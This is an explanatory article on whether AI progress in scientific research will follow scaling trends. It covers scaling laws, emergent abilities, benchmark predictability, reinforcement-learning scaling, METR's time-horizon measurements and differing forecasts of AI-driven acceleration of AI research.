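# Whether AI progress in scientific research will follow the scaling trends

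## What it means for AI progress to be on trend

Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved along curves that look regular. Developers use more computing power for each generation, the new systems score higher on tests, and forecasters extrapolate the trends. People disagree about how far these trends will continue, especially for AI that does scientific research. AI that does research on AI itself is a special case because it could change how quickly its successors arrive.

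Two forecasters can draw different conclusions from the same curve. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, used recent test scores to extend a well-known chart of the length of task that AI systems can complete. He estimated that the best available systems can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam accepts that the curve may be accurate for the tests behind it but rejects Todd's estimate as a guide to real work. Using data published by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, he calculates that AI systems inside the company reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that test scores give an estimate 33 times longer at the same success rate.

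The two men disagree about whether success on tests carries over to research, so better arithmetic would not settle this. Such disagreements are common. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

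### How developers build and measure AI systems

The systems in question are mostly large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training. The model guesses the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more probable. The model's average penalty for bad guesses is its prediction error, and the amount of calculation used to train it is called "compute". A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its compute. In the simplest version, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by the same percentage each time compute grows tenfold.

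Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent gains come increasingly from these later stages of training and from letting models use more compute when answering. Older scaling charts plot only the compute used in initial training, so they leave out part of what now drives progress.

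An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, in a loop. It takes an action, receives the result and picks the next action without a person approving each step. Research automation means AI systems doing research work that people did before, with or without human direction, and most claims about it are about agents.

Someone who wants a proof or a drug cares less about a trained model's prediction error than about its downstream capability, which is what it can do on actual tasks. Researchers measure this capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Single benchmarks soon become too easy, so some groups combine many of them into a capability index, which gives each model one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, popularised another measure, the time horizon.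 This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

Benchmarks tend to use verifiable tasks, where results are easy to check reliably, such as writing a formal proof or reducing a program's running time. Reinforcement learning is also better suited to these tasks, because it needs a way to check results. In open-ended research, the investigator must also choose the question, the evidence that would answer it, and when to change course. There is no easy way to check those choices, and judging them may take years.

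### From computing power to discovery

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* summarizes the usual argument that, if recent trends hold, agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and automated AI research could then compress years of progress into months. A forecast of this type depends on six linked claims, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

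1. Inputs keep growing. Developers go on finding more compute, data, electricity and money. Chip shipments, capital spending and power contracts test this directly. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the compute of the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the installed stock of leading AI chips grows only about 2.3-fold. A single run occupies some 2.5% of that stock, which leaves room for a while, but at those rates one run would need all of it in roughly five to seven years.

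2. Prediction error falls predictably as inputs grow. The evidence is the record of training runs at different scales, and companies hold most of it. OpenAI recently published a series for its own models' perplexity, a restatement of prediction error as the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty, and thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* reports that the company proposed it as a public gauge of progress.

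3. Benchmark scores follow. Here the evidence consists of test results across successive models. The regularity has a condition attached, since Epoch AI claims it only for tasks on which scaling has already begun to help. Its example of a task without such progress was to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem". By November 2026 Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, could point to an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that appears to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems. An ability can be missing from every trend line shortly before it arrives.

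4. Research tasks follow benchmarks. Controlled tests, in which agents attempt pieces of real research and experts grade the results, are the natural check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one: METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the same models were strong at coding.

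5. Completed tasks become discoveries. A thousand finished analyses may yield nothing new, or may wait in a queue for a laboratory. Any drug that clinical trials bring to approval by 2030 is, by Epoch AI's account, already in development. The public record of results is the evidence here; Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, in a research note for METR, examined series of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms for signs of a faster rate.

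6. Discoveries in AI feed back into the pace. The evidence comes from inside AI companies and from economic models. It turns on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises the output or speed of a person or team. Uplift is easy to overstate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) cautions that eight times the code is not eight times the research, though he still infers an uplift above two.

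Even a correct figure for uplift would not be enough to work out the speed of progress. A team whose members each work twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, and if the team is short of compute, its models may improve only slightly sooner.

Someone can accept most of these links and still reject the forecast. Naam does not deny that compute has grown or that benchmark scores have risen, but he objects to the step from benchmarks to research tasks. Some links have also been measured better than others. The data on compute cover about fifteen years, whereas the internal OpenAI data that Naam uses begin in January 2026 and come from the company itself. Extrapolation is therefore best supported for compute, the link farthest from scientific discovery.

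### Predictability and speed

Progress is on trend when it continues at the rate, and in the mathematical form, fitted to past data. That is a claim about predictability, not about speed alone. Take a time horizon that grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time elapsed in months and d is the doubling time in months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if d is seven months and eightfold if d is four months. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples, both growth rates appear as straight lines, and the four-month line is steeper. A doubling every four months is on trend if the past data show a doubling every four months. If d then rose to seven months, progress would have fallen below the trend, even though the horizon would still more than triple each year.

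Predicted dates depend heavily on the rate. Going from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take one working month, about 20 days, requires 4.3 doublings, which take 17 months at the faster rate and 30 months at the slower one.

The form of the trend matters more in the long run, and is harder to determine from the data. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Going from a day to a month would then take about 15 months, compared with 17 if the doubling time stayed constant, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference. Twenty doublings, however, would take 35 months instead of 80. The formula even implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months, which no physical process can achieve. Still, forecasters who fit this form to the early data will agree closely about next year with those who fit a constant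 doubling time, even though their forecasts for the next decade will be completely different.

Measurement is often too coarse to choose between them. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra extended METR's trend and guessed that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a new model was measured at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end was barely above the previous best model's time horizon, and the high end was far beyond what she had thought likely for December.

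Whether a given pace counts as a speed-up also depends on the baseline. The acceleration factor is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in an earlier period, so it is meaningless unless that period is stated. Williams gives METR's doubling time as roughly seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024. Today's pace is therefore about twice the trend since 2019, but on trend if the baseline starts in 2024.

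Progress can also speed up without large jumps. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments for very rapid gains that year, which might have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he instead found that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

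A curve can bend upward even when none of the underlying trends has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of leading AI companies and finds growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. On a logarithmic chart the total looks close to straight. The growth rate rises largely because Anthropic, which has been growing tenfold a year, makes up more and more of the total, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold. Capability charts can mislead in a similar way. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders rather than from advancing the frontier faster.

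### Three positions

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, expects the trend to continue. In a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, it argues that no known obstacle looks strong enough to stop the growth of inputs before 2030, and that tasks which already improve with scale will keep improving. It expects large gains in desk-based research and smaller ones where progress depends on physical experiments. It declines to predict when general human-level AI will arrive, because existing benchmarks may omit the tasks that are hardest for AI.

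Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects the curve to bend upward. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "intelligence explosion" now seems likely to come in 2027. The reasoning behind this view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how a company hands more of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the model after that arrives sooner still. The most discussed evidence for this view came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic had redacted much of the underlying data from the assessment.

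The term "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because sources define it differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies it to any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human intervention. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic already meets the broad definition, but it doesn't meet the narrow one because people still direct the work. Self-improvement in the broad sense need not lead to runaway progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance may only keep progress on its existing trend.

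Nathan Lambert takes a third view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He does not expect present methods to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best human experts in practically every intellectual field. He does think that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years, and he finds it reasonable that AI could automate research on the initial training of today's class of models in two to three years. But he argues that this work is unusually easy to verify, because it has measures to optimise, such as training speed or cost per answer, and that automating it makes experiments far easier to run without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

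So Lambert and Kokotajlo can agree that AI will take over much of the labour of building AI. They disagree about whether cheaper and faster experiments lead to new kinds of ability or only to more efficient versions of existing ones. Williams similarly separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale in the wider debate. He argues that the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale that enthusiasts predict. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or levels off, for instance because data or energy runs short, but also plausible that it continues at its recent rate or accelerates sharply.

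## Whether training scale predicts what a model can do

Developers can forecast a language model's prediction error with some confidence before they train it. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder, and researchers disagree about how much harder.

### The scaling law for prediction error

The usual form of the scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a single formula to the results of many training runs:

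L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or average prediction error. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training text. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from having a finite model and finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

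Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula's five constants to all the observed losses at once, using a measure of fit that limits the influence of outlying runs. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens should reach a loss of 2.58. Increasing both tenfold lowers the predicted loss to 2.13, and doing so again lowers it to 1.91. Each of these steps halves the part of the loss above E. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so each step also needs a hundred times more compute.

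Developers can also use the formula to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. Google DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters, but according to the formula, the best size for its compute was about 40 billion, with far more training text.

The exponents have been harder to estimate than the general form. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of model size and training time, but they concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that developers therefore trained several early models on too little text.

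In their own experiments, on models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues found that a study can easily miss the scaling law if it tests too few settings. Before each run, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. They warn that even then, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

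The formula also leaves out much that affects abilities. Its loss is an average over a huge body of text, so the same improvement could come from slightly better guesses at common words or much better guesses at the next line of a proof. Its constants hold for one kind of training data. And it covers only initial training, although *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can shift scores substantially without changing the compute used in initial training.

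### Emergent abilities

Researchers noticed early that abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes an example from OpenAI's first GPT model. Radford and colleagues tested whether the model could identify the mood of a sentence by comparing the probabilities it gave to "very positive" and "very negative" as the next words. Its score jumped at some point during training.

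In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported sudden jumps of this sort between models of different sizes. On some tasks, every model below a certain size scored close to chance, and larger ones did much better. Forecasters could not predict these "emergent abilities" from tests of small models.

A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of the jumps to how researchers scored the tests. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI publicised the finding in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). Many tests give no credit for an answer that is almost right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability p^50.

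| Probability that a step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% |

A test with partial credit would show a modest, steady gain from 45 steps to 49.5, while the all-or-nothing test shows models going from almost never completing the task to usually completing it. Small tests exaggerate this jump. The weakest model in the table has about a 60% chance of completing none of 100 such tasks, so a researcher would probably record its ability as zero.

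This explanation makes jumps easier to understand, but they still matter because the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for much of research. For example, one false step invalidates a proof. To predict that score, a forecaster would have to measure p in smaller models and know how many steps the task has. The assumption that steps are independent also fails for an agent that checks its own work. If an agent with p = 0.90 notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate rises from 0.5% to 8%, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

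The choice of metric does not account for every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric. Du and colleagues found that some abilities become predictable only after the loss falls below a threshold, so the loss is of little use for predicting those abilities in models that have not reached it.

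Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that a training run could refute the claim that error falls as a power of compute. In their view, the claim that new abilities will emerge as error falls can't be refuted, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Even simple tests can break the link between loss and score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and looked for the point at which predictability disappears. For each question, they measured how closely the model's result tracked training compute. The calculation of a score has four steps:

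1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of that probability is a prediction error for one question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.
2. The researcher converts the logarithm back into an ordinary probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations with compute do not change.
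3. The researcher discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Now only about 40% of the questions have a correlation above 0.75.
4. The model scores one point if the correct choice has the highest probability and none otherwise. The correlations fall further.

Prediction becomes harder at the third step because the result now also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong choice gets 0.2 and the model scores a point. If it puts all 0.6 on a single wrong choice, it scores nothing, even though its prediction error on the correct answer is the same.

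Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel over many questions. When probability moves from one wrong choice to another, the score changes only if one of the two had enough probability to compete with the correct choice, so shifts in one direction do not offset shifts in the other. A better forecast would need a separate scaling trend for each wrong choice on each question. They found some signs that this might be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude.

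The models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters, and most tests of research ability do not use multiple choice. The result therefore helps explain why one common type of benchmark is hard to forecast, but it is weaker evidence about whether agents will become better at research.

### How often scores follow a law

Lourie, Hu and Cho measured how common predictable scores are by checking whether performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues followed a simple curve as the loss fell. It did on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

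Small differences in the set-up could change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one team's data but an irregular one in the data of Gadre and colleagues, who used fewer answer choices. For one reading test, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise researchers to confirm that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it, but acknowledge that better methods may remove some of the irregularities.

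Researchers at Apple reached a more favourable result later the same year. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from training compute, without going through the loss. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a model that starts at 1% goes to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. Progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again, although the formula never changes.

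The 50-step example leads to nearly the same equation. If the error rate at each step shrinks as a power of compute, so does −log Q for the whole task. This may partly explain why the formula works, but Krajewski and colleagues offer no explanation.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the benchmark scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. In a direct comparison, methods that predict the loss first and then convert it into a score had errors about three times as large, even though some of them fitted the smaller runs better.

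The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and a fixed mix of data, and they fitted the curve without scores less than 5 points above chance. This excludes the range where a sudden jump would surprise a forecaster. They also found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. When they trained on general web text alone, performance on code and mathematics stayed near chance. So their formula, like Epoch AI's forecasts, covers only abilities that have already begun to appear. The forecast is also short-range, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 6.7 in little more than a year.

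*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the single formula with a small neural network trained on public records of past training runs. The network predicts the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the early part of the curve and detailed losses. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The gain suggests that scores follow patterns that simple formulas don't capture, though the method can't make predictions until part of the curve is available.

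A model's loss can also be a good measure of its present abilities even where it is a poor predictor of future ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues draw on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. This supports OpenAI's proposal to compare models by perplexity, but only when the training data are the same. The finding does not show which abilities a further fall in loss will bring.

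### Single tasks and averages

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue against extrapolating from a model's error to its abilities. They point out that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text. Users care about whether larger models acquire new abilities, and no comparable regularity guarantees that they will keep doing so. If models mostly learn tasks that appear in their training text, more text will stop helping once it adds no new tasks.

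*Is AI progress slowing down?*, a follow-up by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes how confidence in larger models faltered when news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next generation of models. Bengio and colleagues found that progress continued, but increasingly through reinforcement learning and compute used while answering. The scaling law for prediction error covers neither. The objection is right about what the law can predict, but it is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because abilities can also improve for reasons the law leaves out.

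*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, put the objection to a simple test by comparing how much models improved on individual tasks from one size to the next. If some tasks are easy to learn and others hard, a large gain between a small and a medium model should predict another between the medium model and a large one. The correlation was close to zero for several families of models. For Google's PaLM, the gain from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the next gain.

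Readers of the post offered two explanations. The first was noise, since many of the tasks had only about 100 questions. The reply was that pure noise should produce a negative correlation, because a lucky score for the medium model makes the first gain look bigger and the second smaller. Other readers thought a weak real signal might be cancelling this effect. The second explanation was that each task follows its own S-shaped curve, with the steep part at a different model size. Three widely spaced models would then often fall on either side of a task's rise, so the first gain would not predict the second well.

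If that is right, averages over many tasks should be much smoother than results on single tasks, and this is the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Averaging reduces random error. A model that gets half its answers right has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 questions but 0.5 on 10,000. Averaging also smooths out sudden jumps, because if 100 tasks each go from failure to success at a different amount of compute, the average rises one percentage point at a time. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. Before OpenAI finished GPT-4, it used models with a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average result on a set of programming problems, although performance on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew.

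The reply holds for general capability, and it explains why a capability index can follow a steady trend while scores on single tests jump within months, as they did on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It is less useful for predicting when AI will be able to do a particular kind of research, because an average does not show which task will come next and covers only the tasks that someone chose to include.

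Forecasters can try to predict a model's score on a specific test rather than an average. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to do this and checked them against the past results of 38 models. Some methods predict the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a capability index, and then convert it into a score on the test.

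Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's comparisons of models' answers, and then used that rating to predict an agent's score on tests of software work, computer security and machine-learning research. They predicted that by the start of 2026 a basic agent would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and a state-of-the-art agent would solve 87%. The 33-point gap comes from how well developers equip and specialise the agent, and it is larger than the errors that researchers try to reduce in most scaling studies. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low because it didn't account for recent advances in using compute while answering. Because the method starts from a date, it also assumes that the pace of past releases will continue, which is the point in dispute.

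### Compute spent while answering

A developer can also improve results after training by letting a model try a problem several times. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law for this on programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

Here k is the number of attempts, Q is the share of problems on which at least one attempt passes, and C is training compute, as before. For a given model, −log Q falls as a power of k, so each doubling of k shrinks it by the same percentage. The last term allows the benefit of extra attempts to depend on training, and in the data, better-trained models gain more from them. The researchers fitted the law to smaller models with up to 32 attempts. Its average error on the remaining data was 2.8 percentage points.

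A law of this kind exists, but it requires a way to identify the successful attempt. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A computer can easily find the correct attempt if the task is to write a program or a formal proof, but a researcher with 100 proposed explanations of a laboratory result still has to work out which one is right. The law also doesn't cover models that use their extra compute on one long chain of reasoning.

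### Reinforcement learning

Initial training has a formula that many groups have tested over a wide range of scales. For reinforcement learning the evidence is newer and narrower. The largest systematic study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPU-hours). They fitted an S-shaped curve, written here with slightly different symbols:

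R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of test problems that the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved before. R_max is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 1, a model has made 75% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times.

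The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and set 1,000 problems aside for testing. They fitted a curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training, then continued training to 100,000, where the results closely matched the prediction. This is a success, but it covers only a doubling of training compute. The fit also leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and some training methods they tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours.

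The ceiling also depends on the method. A more precise number format in one part of the model raised the estimated R_max from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better at first had lower ceilings, so early results could be misleading. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so it implies that extra compute alone will eventually stop helping. This limit need not apply to the field as a whole, because developers can change the method, the model and the problems.

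A model that does well on the subject it was trained on may not do well on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The researchers also fitted curves to results from early in training, and found that the curves' accuracy in predicting later results depended on the training problems and the subject tested.

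They also examined whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. On most mathematics tests, the models solved more problems at the first attempt after training than before, but fewer within 1,024 attempts. This fits the second view, since training seems to favour some strategies over others that a few problems require. Qwen's answers to a given question used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies after training, down from 3.24.

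Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model new strategies. Training raised Qwen's success rate on a planning task from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 earlier answers to the same question. But 16 answers are too few to show that a strategy was new to the model, and Cheng and colleagues' theory can explain both gains and losses without any new strategies. For research, whether training adds new strategies matters most on problems that today's models never solve, where reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reward.

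*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits laws for performance and for the best model size, but argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments, meaning the settings in which a model acts and earns rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves, whereas the text used in initial training stays the same. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to problems whose answers a program can check. For open-ended research, the shape of the curve would depend on what the developer chose to reward.

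## Measured trends in general capability

Scaling laws leave out much of what now improves models, so most forecasters instead extrapolate from how measured abilities have changed over time. They rely mainly on two series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. Forecasters disagree about how long the faster growth will last and how closely either series reflects a researcher's work.

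### How METR builds a time horizon

To measure the length of its tasks, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates.

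The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. An agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

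t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Alexander Barry works through these formulas in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon, h, is 11 hours 59 minutes, but the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. This tenfold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.6, whereas a β of 1 would give a fourfold gap. A low β means the model still fails fairly often on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

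A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

### The series since GPT-4

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method at METR, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Time Horizon 1.1 tasks give these estimates:

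| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
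| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The first five rows come from the results METR (2026) published with *Time Horizon 1.1* in January, before a correction on 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last two rows postdate the correction.

The mistake was in METR's curve fitting, which penalised steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve through those results crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the penalty lengthened strong models' 50% horizons. It also shortened the 80% horizons of all models.

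The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In its January update, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered largely the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

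Even the larger set soon became too easy. METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February, and warned when it added Mythos Preview in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR released an updated test in November. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continue to grow exponentially on it.

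### How the choice of window sets the forecast

METR gives three doubling times for the same series: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A forecaster can use them to estimate when the horizon will reach a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Growing to that length from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 takes 3.8 doublings, or log₂(167/12).

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Months until the 50% horizon is 167 hours | Months until the 80% horizon is 167 hours |
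|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 | 21 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 | 31 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 25 | 46 |

In three forecasts, the 50% horizon reaches one month in January 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028. All three start from the same measurement and assume exponential growth, and they differ only in how much past data they use. A short window reflects present methods, but a few unusually good releases can change the slope of the trend. Lengthening the window adds data, though much of it concerns models that developers trained by older methods.

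The starting point is also uncertain. At the fastest rate, a one-month horizon is 15 months away if the horizon in February was 5.3 hours, the low end of the confidence interval, and four months away if it was 66 hours, the high end.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, writes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's horizon. He notes that the original trend reached a horizon of one working month in 2030. The slow forecast in the table uses nearly the same doubling time but reaches that horizon about two years earlier, because it starts from a recent model that was already well above the old trend line.

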